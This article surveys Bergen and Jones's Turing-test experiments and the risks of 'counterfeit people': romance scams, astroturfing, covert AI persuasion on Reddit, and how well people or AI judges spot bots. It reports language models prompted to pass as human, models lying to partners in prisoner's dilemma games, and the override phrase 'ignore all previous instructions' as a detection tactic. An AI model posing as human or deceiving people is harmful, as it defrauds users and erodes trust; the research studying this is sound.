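# Benjamin Bergen on counterfeit people, online deception and AI disclosure

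## Who Bergen is and what his Turing tests found

Benjamin Bergen is a professor of cognitive science at the University of California San Diego. Since 2023 he and Cameron Jones have run experiments on whether people can tell, from typed conversation alone, that they are talking to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the latest, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026, people who chatted with a person and a model side by side often picked the model as the human. Jones did the research while earning his doctorate at San Diego, and he now teaches psychology at Stony Brook University. The two have also written a long review of the risks of manipulation and deception by language models. Bergen has made almost all his arguments on the subject jointly with Jones. He has made few remarks on his own, and most come from a May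 2026 news release from his university.

The experiments are versions of the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as "the imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. Many researchers use a simpler two-party form, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human or machine.

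### Counterfeit people

Jones and Bergen call the systems that worry them "counterfeit people," a phrase from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett wrote that anyone could now use AI to create fake people who pass as real in many online settings. He argued that societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a serious crime because money works only while people trust it, and that conversation depends on trust in the same way. He wanted similar laws against both making counterfeit people and "passing along" them. In a Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he ranked the loss of trust above the loss of jobs among the dangers of AI.

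Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, disputes the history behind the comparison. He argues that forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay debts, and that this explains the death penalty better than harm to society does. Penalties softened in the nineteenth century as power moved to parliaments. Schliesser grants that false money causes some inflation but thinks the harm was modest. He still takes Dennett's warning seriously, but questions how much the analogy proves.

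Jones and Bergen picked up the idea within months. Their first Turing test paper, from October 2023, mentions "counterfeit humans" in a passage on why the test matters and cites Dennett on the loss of trust. In March 2025, they released the first version of the paper that PNAS later published. It has a section called "Counterfeit People", which defines a counterfeit person as a system that can robustly imitate a human. Jones and Bergen also use the money comparison a little differently from Dennett. They worry about debasement, in which plentiful simulated company lowers the value of real company. This could happen even if nobody commits fraud.

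### Why they use a Turing test

Dennett thought it a "terrible irony" that an industry devoted to fooling people had grown out of Turing's innocent proposal. Jones and Bergen use Turing's test to measure how well machines can now fool people.

Philosophers have argued since 1950 over whether a machine that passed the test would be intelligent. Some call the test too easy, because people readily see minds in simple programs. Others call it too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the human need only be honest. Jones and Bergen hold that a pass is at best probabilistic evidence of one humanlike kind of intelligence. They run the test mainly because a program's ability to make people believe it is human has consequences, whatever is going on inside the program. Deception here means causing a false belief, which does not require the system to intend anything.

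They also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This idea is broader because it covers a company that quietly replaces its support staff as well as a scammer who uses machines to pose as a hundred suitors. For both purposes, the useful result is the rate at which machines pass as human, tracked as models change.

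### The two-party tests

Jones and Bergen (2023) ran the first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, on a public website. They recruited players through social media and paired each interrogator with one witness for up to five minutes. The page looked like an ordinary messaging app, and the software delayed the machines' replies to mimic typing. The machine witnesses were 45 combinations of model, instructions and settings, most built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Players completed 6,845 games, of which the researchers kept 4,730. They discarded nearly all the others because the interrogator had met only machines in the previous three games and had reason to expect another.

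Jones and Bergen scored each witness by its pass rate, the share of conversations in which the interrogator judged it human. The best GPT-4 prompt reached 49.7% over 855 games and the worst only 6%. Human witnesses reached 66%. A human rate this low is to be expected once people believe that machines can write well, because they then start to mistake other people for machines. Some human witnesses also pretended to be bots for fun, and nobody received a reward for playing properly. Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous.

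One of the machine witnesses, ELIZA, was much older than the rest. It is a chatbot from the 1960s that matches patterns in what the user types and returns stock replies in the manner of a psychotherapist. Its early users still credited it with understanding, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen included it partly to see how far such credulity goes and partly as a check on the experiment. If a modern model scores 50%, interrogators may have found it indistinguishable from a person, or they may have been clicking at random. Random clicking would give ELIZA 50% as well, but it got 22%, so the interrogators were paying attention.

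ELIZA is an imperfect measure of gullibility, though, because some of the people who mistook it for a human had a reason. In 2023 it outscored every witness built on GPT-3.5, the older model behind the original ChatGPT, and some interrogators explained that they had thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

Jones and Bergen (2024) tightened the design in their second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and their criterion for a pass before collecting data. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that pays research participants, and each person played a single five-minute round. Some served as human witnesses. The researchers randomly assigned the others, the interrogators, to question a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.

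The pass rates were 54% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% again for ELIZA and 67% for humans. GPT-4 passed by the preregistered criterion because its rate did not differ significantly from chance, while ELIZA's was clearly below chance. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this result, since interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, and so could tell the two apart to some extent.

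That gap closed in a replication with undergraduates, which Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added to the published version of the same paper. The newer GPT-4o, with the same prompt, had a pass rate of 77%, against 71% for humans. But pass rates in a two-party test can be high because interrogators lean towards answering "human", which raises every witness's score, and the format never penalises that bias.

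### The three-party test

Turing's original arrangement removes this problem because an interrogator who judges the machine to be human must also judge a real person to be the machine. The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and can compare them directly. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

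In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the five-minute version with 126 San Diego undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. The interrogator had a split screen with one conversation on each side. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The score is now the machine's win rate, which is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it as the human. Chance is 50%.

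Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's openly available LLaMa-3.1-405B, were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who is familiar with internet culture and writes in slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds and LLaMa won 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt, won 21%.

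The table gives the win rates by group, along with those from a later replication with longer conversations. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
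| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5's result is stronger evidence than a score of 50% would have been. A finding of "no difference from chance" could always mean that the experiment was too small, or the judges too careless, to detect a real difference. ELIZA's low score is some evidence against this, but a win rate well above chance is more direct evidence, because carelessness pushes scores towards 50% and not past it. If interrogators had tossed coins, GPT-4.5 would have won about 127 of its 254 persona rounds, but it won 185. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, since it beat chance on Prolific but not among the undergraduates.

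Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so "indistinguishable" can seem an odd word for it. Strictly, they were telling the model and the person apart but labelling them the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many real people did. Jones and Bergen also point out that the human witnesses were not told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old, as the model was, and might have done as well if they had been.

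Critics objected to the five-minute limit after the first version appeared. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) contrasts it with a three-party test that let people talk for as long as they liked, and cites ten experiments in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine nine times. The paper's version of the test adds a preliminary quiz and bonus payments.

Jones and Bergen give a partial answer in the PNAS paper, for which they recruited another 205 people from Prolific to play 396 fifteen-minute games with no option to stop early. The median conversation ran to 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. It won 59.3% of its rounds (89 of 150), which is only marginally above chance after statistical correction. LLaMa won 55.6%, which is not significantly above chance, and ELIZA dropped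 to 16.8%.

So even with the extra ten minutes, interrogators could not reliably find the human. It is less clear whether the time helped them at all. GPT-5's lower score cannot settle this, because both the model and the conversation length changed. LLaMa is the only modern model tested at both lengths with the same kind of participants. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, which could easily be chance with around 150 games at each length. The replication did not test the effect of incentives, and Jones and Bergen list paid stakes, expert interrogators and conversations of an hour or more as future work.

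### What the persona changed, and Bergen's reading

The instructions people gave the models made as much difference as the choice of model. Under the basic prompt, which told GPT-4.5 exactly what it had to achieve but not how, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's May 2026 release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so.

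This dependence is awkward for a debate about machine intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that every AI system, including ELIZA, runs on somebody's instructions, and that developers could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. The dependence matters much less for the question of counterfeit people, because anyone who wants a model to pass can write the prompt. Jones, speaking for himself in the same release, called it "relatively easy" to do.

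Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing how much they knew. The 2023 study offers some support for this. Prompts that asked for more spelling and grammar errors generally did better, and one GPT-4 prompt rose from 35% to 50% when it asked for some errors instead of few. However, those comparisons were small and uneven, and typing errors cannot fully explain the results of a three-party test, because the rival witness is a real person who makes them too.

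Bergen concludes that the meaning of the Turing test has changed. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said. Turing wanted to know whether machines could rival human intelligence, and he imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. Machines now answer many such questions faster and more accurately than people do, so a flawless answer may reveal that the respondent is a machine. If so, a win rate applies only to the time when it was measured, because it depends on what people then expected of machines as well as on the model. Both expectations and models have changed since these experiments, and newer systems have superseded every model that Jones and Bergen tested, including GPT-5.

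## How passing as human could serve fraud, propaganda and selling, and weaken trust

"There are lots of people who would like to use bots," Bergen said in UC San Diego's release, to talk others into giving up their social security numbers, voting for a party or buying a product. He was describing motives, not how a bot would do this or how often it would succeed. Jones and Bergen had already addressed both questions in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models.

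### What a false identity adds

Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it covertly exploits weaknesses in that decision-making, and deception is manipulation through a false belief. By these definitions, a bot that poses as a voter deceives people even if everything it says about the election is true, because they falsely believe it is a voter.

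People may resist some kinds of influence when they come from a machine. Jones and Bergen cite research on people's aversion to machines that make moral decisions and their reluctance to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Other appeals depend on a real person being behind them. A story about losing one's savings is worthless as testimony if nobody lost any savings, and people feel no pressure to conform to neighbours they know do not exist. A system that passes as human can use all of these appeals.

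Evidence is mixed on whether messages are less persuasive when people believe they come from an AI. In a study by Karinshak and colleagues, which the review describes, people rated messages as more trustworthy and persuasive when the label credited doctors or a US health agency instead of an AI, whoever had really written them. Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a person or GPT-4 without telling them which, and participants who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about 75% of the time. Even so, when GPT-4 had personal details such as their age and politics, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 82% higher than in debates between two people.

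A program can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a human con artist could keep up, and it can draw people out with questions and use what they said last week. It also doesn't feel the embarrassment that might make a person falter in the middle of a lie. Whoever runs the program can measure which messages work and train it on the results.

Jones and Bergen argued in their 2024 Turing test paper, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, that their results "likely set a lower bound" on deception in ordinary life, where people may not be on their guard. That is reasonable, since interrogators in a Turing test are there only to spot the machine. But a scammer also has to get a stranger to reply, hold their interest for weeks and then ask for something valuable, and a five-minute chat doesn't test those skills.

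### Fraud

The best-known fraud in the review is a theft from Arup, an engineering firm. Criminals used generative AI to pose as the firm's chief financial officer and persuaded an employee to send them $25 million. This kind of fraud exploits an employee's existing trust in a particular person, whereas the model in the Turing tests had to pass as someone the interrogator had never met. The closest criminal use of that ability is the long con, in which a swindler befriends a stranger before asking for money.

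In 2024, Jones and Bergen discussed long cons by language models mostly as a possibility. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues investigated how close such cons were to happening. The team, which included researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. Workers in these operations find targets through "wrong number" texts or messages on dating sites, then chat with promising ones for weeks or months under an invented identity. Once a target trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who steer the target to a fake cryptocurrency platform.

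In one Myanmar scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found and befriended targets. This work is typing, much of it from scripts, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Gressel and colleagues report that scam organisations already use language models widely.

They then ran a week-long experiment on the befriending stage. They told 22 participants that they would be chatting with two people, but one was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants trusted the model more than the human operator and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. With so few participants, the size of that gap is very uncertain, and people who sign up for a study may be more willing than most to go along with a stranger. The experiment also did not include the investment stage, which the real operations reserve for their senior staff.

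But even a model that was only as good as the workers could change the business. Befriending someone takes so much labour that scammers quickly drop people who seem poor or unreceptive. If the labour cost almost nothing, they would have less reason to be choosy. Content filters would not help much. Gressel and colleagues tried three popular ones on romance scam conversations, and they caught none, probably because a friendly chat contains nothing objectionable. The researchers acknowledge that the syndicates may prefer to keep their present system, which is already very profitable.

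The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), there were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the losses from all the crimes in the report, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts at almost $21 billion.

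That share is hard to interpret. It covers cloned voices, bogus videos and forged documents as well as chat, so it overstates what scammers gained from conversation alone. But a complaint counts as AI-related only if somebody noticed or suspected the AI, and the victim of a really good imitation would not. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has an estimate of $6.3 billion (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026), about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's number scaled up for unreported crime and adds little independent evidence about AI.

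### Propaganda

People were faking public opinion with computers well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (Schneier, 2020) describes an experiment in which Max Weiss, a Harvard student, generated 1,000 different comments on a proposal about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to the government. The administrators of Medicaid.gov took them for the concerns of real people. Weiss then identified the comments and asked the administrators to remove them.

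Faking grassroots support in this way, or astroturfing, works by making a view look common. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so no single comment has to be persuasive. Jones and Bergen suggest that governments could use language models at home to flood forums with apparent support for their policies, and abroad to pose as voters during other countries' elections. Lobbyists and campaign groups could swamp public consultations much as Weiss did, but with submissions personal enough to pass for letters from constituents.

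Some of this has already happened. The review cites the researchers Linvill and Warren, who found a network of 600 X accounts that used language models and had made over 130,000 posts aimed at influencing the 2024 US presidential election. OpenAI reported disrupting more than 20 networks that used its models in influence operations. AM 920 The Answer's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* describes an earlier network on X called fox8, whose bots held realistic exchanges with one another and with human users. This activity tricked X's recommendation algorithm into showing their posts to more people, and the bots gained many followers. Some posted stock refusals that identified them as AI language models.

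These cases leave little doubt that people run such networks, but they are poor evidence about whether the networks change votes. A network can post 130,000 times and reach almost no readers, and people who follow an account aren't necessarily persuaded by it. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because operators careless enough to post an AI model's refusal message are easier to catch.

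A more recent case is closer to what Jones and Bergen have in mind. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security released documents about an influence operation called GoLaxy, which combines harvested data and profiles of its targets with AI personas. Older bots only spread messages, but a persona tailored to what its operator knows about a reader could, in principle, become that reader's acquaintance. The documents describe what GoLaxy is designed to do, which is not evidence that it works.

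### Selling

Companies need counterfeit people less than criminals and propagandists do. Jones and Bergen expect firms to write a different advert for every customer, slip sponsored suggestions into chatbots' answers, and train customer service bots to increase sales. A firm can do all of this with a bot openly labelled as a bot, as long as customers don't notice the sales pitch.

They often do fail, to judge by an experiment in the review by Werner and colleagues. GPT-4 played a customer service agent instructed to steer people towards one of two books. 68% of participants chose that book, and only 38% thought the model was biased. But the experiment had no control group to show how many would have chosen the book anyway, and participants had nothing to gain by choosing well.

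Jones and Bergen also warn that a bot rewarded for sales may learn to deceive customers without being told to. In a related study, Bergen and Samuel Taylor had language models exchange messages with partners while playing simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. A model might promise to cooperate and then betray its partner. Models sent significantly more deceptive messages when their partner had yet to move and a lie could still affect the outcome. In that condition, LLaMa-70B deceived its partner as much as half the time.

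A false identity is useful when the pitch seems to come from another customer, because a customer's recommendation is worth something only if that customer has used the product. Customers can also use AI to get money out of companies. In a public collection of consumer complaints, Shin and Kim found that firms paid compensation for 56% of those that AI had probably written, compared with 37% of the rest. People who use AI for their complaints may differ from other customers in ways that matter to a firm. But participants in an experiment by Shin and Kim also rated real complaints as more likely to succeed after ChatGPT had rewritten them. Nobody in these cases had to lie about being a person, but the AI's help was not visible.

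### The slower harms

Dating apps are a small example of the debasement that worries Jones and Bergen. They note in their review that some apps now suggest messages for users to send. If the suggestions are more charming than what most people write, someone who writes their own may seem dull by comparison. Everyone then has a reason to use the tool, and people learn less about each other.

Chatbot companions also give power to whoever runs them. Some people already describe close and even romantic relationships with chatbots, and Jones and Bergen suggest that such intimacy could give a system influence that normally only a trusted friend or partner has. If advertising pays for these companions, as it pays for web search, their owners could sell that influence to the highest bidder. A company with a popular companion could push millions of users in the same direction at once, which a corrupt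 human friend could not do.

The harm to trust is harder to specify. Jones, speaking for himself in UC San Diego's release, advised people to be "much less confident" that the strangers they meet online are human. The advice is sensible, but it also casts suspicion on real people, whom interrogators in the Turing tests already mistook for machines fairly often. Institutions also come under suspicion when criminals impersonate them, with or without AI. ASIS International reports that fraudsters have posed as employees of the FBI's internet crime centre and offered to recover victims' lost money. Anyone who has heard of that scheme has reason to doubt a genuine call from the centre.

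Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. He argues that persuasion by AI depends on people's trust in it, and that models which start spreading falsehoods will lose that trust. This seems plausible for a chatbot that people use knowingly, because they can remember which product misled them. The argument is weaker for counterfeit people, because somebody who discovers that an online friend was a bot usually doesn't know which model it was, and may well respond by trusting strangers less.

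Jones and Bergen are undecided about where this leads. People might change their opinions more often and for worse reasons, or they might stop listening to unfamiliar arguments altogether. They might also end up better informed, if true arguments beat false ones when both sides have skilled advocates. The review leaves for future research whether people exposed to persuasive AI lose trust over time.

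### How large the effects are

Much of the evidence in the review suggests that language models are not unusually persuasive. Bai and colleagues found that AI-written messages on issues such as a smoking ban shifted opinions by 2–4%, about as much as human-written ones. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models, and the largest raised agreement with a policy by around 10%, compared with about 8.5% for human writers. Jones and Bergen put the typical effect at 4–8%. That is respectable for a persuasion experiment but, in their view, unlikely to produce the worst imagined harms. Advertisers and political consultants already persuade people for a living, and rival campaigns using the same models might cancel each other out.

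Larger models would not necessarily be much more persuasive, either. By extrapolation from Hackenburg and colleagues' results, a model a hundred times larger would be only about 1.25 percentage points more persuasive. But that forecast covers single written messages and considers only size. Few of the studies in the review used the techniques that should increase persuasion most, such as training a model specifically to persuade or letting it build rapport before it asks for anything.

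An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to some of these harms. A scammer doesn't need to persuade the average person, because a scam is profitable if one target in a thousand sends money and the other 999 conversations cost almost nothing. An election campaign does need to persuade many people, so small effects are more reassuring there, although a shift of even a few percent could decide a close race if it lasted until polling day and changed votes as well as questionnaire answers. Astroturfing works through the apparent number of supporters, which an experiment with a single message does not measure.

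The journal version of the review, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), still describes models as "roughly as persuasive as untrained human participants". Gressel and colleagues' week-long texting study suggests that this understates what a model can do with more time and a false identity, but it is only one small study.

A much larger test took place on Reddit. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there for months without telling the users. Some accounts claimed personal experience to suit the argument, posing for instance as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the bots changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users did. After an outcry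 over the lack of consent, they decided not to publish it.

The bots' success is striking because they were arguing with real people about opinions those people had chosen to defend. But most forum comments are quick and casual, so the average user is easy to outperform. And since none of the accounts disclosed that they were AI, the experiment can't show how much of their success came from posing as people rather than arguing well.

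## Whether people can learn to spot a machine

If people could learn to recognise a bot from its conversation, they could protect themselves from many of these harms without waiting for companies or governments to act. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests offer some evidence on whether they can. The interrogators answered questions about themselves and gave reasons for their verdicts, and the researchers classified the interrogators' questions. The earliest results were encouraging, but most later ones were not.

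### Knowledge and practice

In the public test of 2023, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who said they knew about language models were more accurate. Most of the difference was between people who knew nothing about the models and those who knew at least a little. Accuracy also rose with the number of games a person had played. Practised players got better at recognising humans as well as machines, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious. One of the weaker GPT-4 witnesses passed as human in 43% of games against first-time players but in only 31% of its games overall.

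These players were volunteers who could stop whenever they liked. Nearly half played only once, and those who kept playing may have been naturally good at the game.

Before the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen predicted that people who knew more about language models would again do better, but neither they nor frequent chatbot users did. Older interrogators were somewhat less accurate, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis of several traits. In the three-party test of 2025, Jones and Bergen found no trait that was associated with accuracy among both the undergraduates and the Prolific participants. The number of games played was associated with accuracy only in the Prolific group. In the fifteen-minute replication, neither age, education, knowledge of language models nor chatbot use predicted who would do well.

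People's ratings of their own knowledge are a crude measure, and the participants were drawn from the general public. Specialists might do much better, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out. But the results give little reason to hope that people will get better at spotting chatbots just by using them more.

In their review of December 2024, Jones and Bergen nevertheless suggest that a short course could help by teaching people how language models work and letting them practise identifying AI-generated text. They cite the 2023 study as evidence but don't mention there that their own preregistered test, released months earlier, had found no benefit from such knowledge. The case for practice is stronger, because participants in the 2024 test played only one round each and had no chance to improve. The three-party test was not a fair trial of practice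 either, since nobody told participants after each round whether they had been right.

The review also points out that about 20% of people in the United States lack moderate proficiency in basic skills such as literacy, and that those who most need the training may be the least likely to take it. Jones and Bergen mention another kind of teaching, which helps people recognise false news stories and weak arguments. This works whether or not the reader can tell who wrote the message.

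### Which questions expose a machine

A course would also need questions to teach, and the ones that seemed to work have changed from one study to the next. The table lists the strategies that were associated with the most and least accurate verdicts. It leaves out direct accusations, and a dash means the paper doesn't single out any poor strategies.

| Test | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
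| 2023, two-party | Using a language other than English; testing humour; asking about human experiences | Asking about opinions, daily activities or the weather |
| 2024, two-party | Asking about logic and maths, human experiences or current events | – |
| 2025, three-party | Saying something odd; trying to override the model's instructions | Asking about human experiences or the weather |

In 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences, such as being in love, were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% across all games. A year later, these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer them easily because their training data is full of people describing such experiences. The interrogators who did best in 2025 typed nonsense or random keys, or told the witness to "ignore all previous instructions", but few people tried either.

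A bot's operator can also prepare it for known tricks. Jones and Bergen wrote the 2024 prompt after studying transcripts from the first test. They told GPT-4 to say it was bad at maths and to ask for English if the interrogator used a language it wasn't supposed to know. Criminals can revise their prompts in the same way, so a list of good questions may not stay useful for long.

A strategy may not have caused the accurate verdicts even in the test where it did well. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, probably because they had worked out the answer before making the accusation. Skilled interrogators may also favour unusual questions but would have done well without them. And an interrogator may start testing a witness in strange ways because its replies are strange, which makes the strategy look effective when the machine was easy to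 spot.

An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning strategies at random. The researchers would tell some interrogators to type nonsense, others to ask about human experiences and others to question the witness however they liked. If the nonsense group did better against the same witnesses, the strategy itself would be the reason. A course would need a similar trial, with some people taking it and others not, and a test some weeks later that included models the course hadn't covered. The trial would also need plenty of human witnesses. Without them, people who had only learned to answer "machine" every time would get a perfect score. Jones and Bergen propose studies of taught techniques and of practice with feedback, but they had not run them when the PNAS paper appeared.

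Better instincts may be hard to teach because interrogators often judge by style, which a persona prompt controls. In 2024, 43% of their reasons concerned style, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators often cited an informal tone when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when the witness really was human, so relying on this cue helped the machines. In the three-party test, interrogators were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness didn't know something an AI should know.

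### Shared local knowledge

The San Diego undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped them, since they were talking to fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or places to eat lunch on campus. That may not be the whole explanation, because the undergraduates also asked more logic and maths questions, and they did better than the Prolific group with all but one of the strategies, including those unrelated to campus life. But even they picked the best model, GPT-4.5 with its persona, as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

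*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a more direct test of shared culture, held in Finland. The researchers expected the Finnish language and Finnish culture to make imitation harder, and they predicted in advance that judges would beat chance. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on national culture, which a model can learn from text. A question about what the canteen served that morning should be harder for a model to answer, unless someone has put the menu in its prompt. But two people can only use such a question if they already share a place, and strangers online usually don't.

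### People who only read, and AI judges

People often come across bots without talking to them, for example when they read an argument on a forum. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether people who only read a conversation are easier to fool than those who take part in it. They had 111 undergraduates play 616 two-party games, then had 50 others from the same student population read 50 transcripts each. The live interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

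This is surprising, because a live interrogator can choose the questions, follow up a suspicious answer and see how long each reply takes. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known what to ask, or the models may have been too good for questioning to help. The readers didn't improve as they worked through their transcripts, but they too received no feedback.

One of the witnesses was GPT-4o with a prompt to write informally and make spelling mistakes. Readers judged it human 84% of the time, but judged the real people human only 73% of the time. They correctly identified ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, as a machine in 88% of cases, so they weren't calling everything human. A bot on a public forum may therefore convince the audience as well as the person it is talking to, which is what an astroturfing campaign needs.

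Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts. It was right only 49% of the time. It labelled 81% of the witnesses human, correctly identifying nearly all the real people but only a quarter of the machines. When the witness was GPT-4o with the informal persona, the judge answered "human" 95% of the time.

Other AI judges have also done badly. In *When machines judge humanness*, which made the news in October 2026, seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, put up to ten questions of their own to hidden participants. They identified an AI only three times in 238 tests. Some of those tests had human participants, so three in 238 is not a detection rate. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives the total as 98 tests, and on that figure the chatbots caught about 3%. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested judges on spoken conversations.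 Nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, while people were 73% accurate. People also beat the AI judges in the group chats described in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), but only half of the participants they labelled human were human.

A judge can fail by asking poor questions or by misreading the answers. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), another October study, examines how judges read the answers. More than 3,800 people each made a single judgement about written responses from humans and from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and both models also served as judges. No judge chose the questions, so any gap between people and models would have to come from how they read the responses.

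These are mostly tests of general chatbots. Programs built to detect AI can do much better. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) describes tests in which people were often close to chance at telling human answers from machine ones. In one task they recognised 55% of the human answers and 61% of the AI ones. Simple AI judges developed for these tests easily outperformed people on most of the language and vision tasks. Live conversation may be harder, because a detector that has learned one model's patterns can fail when the operator switches to another model or writes a new persona. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party test, which researchers can use to measure progress in automated judges.

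In their review, Jones and Bergen discuss using automated tools to look for manipulative messages on social media. They suggest making the tools oversensitive and having people check whatever gets flagged. That could work for detecting manipulation, but it would work less well for detecting machine-written messages if the checkers are no better than the readers in *Judging the Judges*. Jones and Bergen also say that monitoring private channels would be impossible and unethical, and romance scams happen in private chats.

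### What an accusation is worth

A judge who does better than chance can still be wrong most of the time when calling someone a machine, if most strangers are human. At the 2024 pass rates, 67% for humans and 54% for GPT-4, judges would call 33% of humans and 46% of machines a machine. If there were two humans for every machine, about 59% of those calls would be wrong. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Jones and Bergen.

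Suppose someone chats with 1,000 strangers, 100 of them bots, and judges them as well as the 2024 interrogators did. Those interrogators judged GPT-4 to be a machine 46% of the time and real people to be machines 33% of the time. At those rates, this person would correctly identify 46 of the bots but also mistake 297 of the 900 humans for machines. About 13% of the 343 strangers judged to be machines would actually be bots.

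Before the conversation, the chance that a given stranger was a bot was 10%. A verdict of "machine" raises it to 13% and a verdict of "human" lowers it to 8%, so the judge has learned very little from five minutes of questioning. In a later replication with undergraduates, Jones, Bergen and their colleagues reported pass rates of 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for humans. At those rates, only 8% of accusations would be right, compared with 10% if the judge accused strangers at random.

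How often an accusation is right depends on how common bots are. If half of strangers were bots, 58% of accusations would be right at the 2024 rates. If only one in ten were a bot, a judge would have to be nine times as likely to accuse a bot as a person for half of accusations to be right. The 2024 interrogators were about 1.4 times as likely. People who weren't expecting bots would also make fewer accusations, both right and wrong.

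Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers online are human. This fits the calculation, as long as nobody takes it as encouragement to accuse more people. Someone who is unsure about a stranger can decline to send money without accusing them. Jones also said that people need to be "more alert". The experiments give less support for that, because the interrogators were already as alert as anyone is likely to be.

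### Whether people are easier to fool outside the laboratory

Because of that alertness, Jones and Bergen also think their 2024 results probably set a lower bound on how often people are deceived in ordinary life. Someone answering a message on a dating site is thinking about other things and may never consider that the sender could be a machine. Testing the sender with nonsense words or an order to ignore all previous instructions would also be rude.

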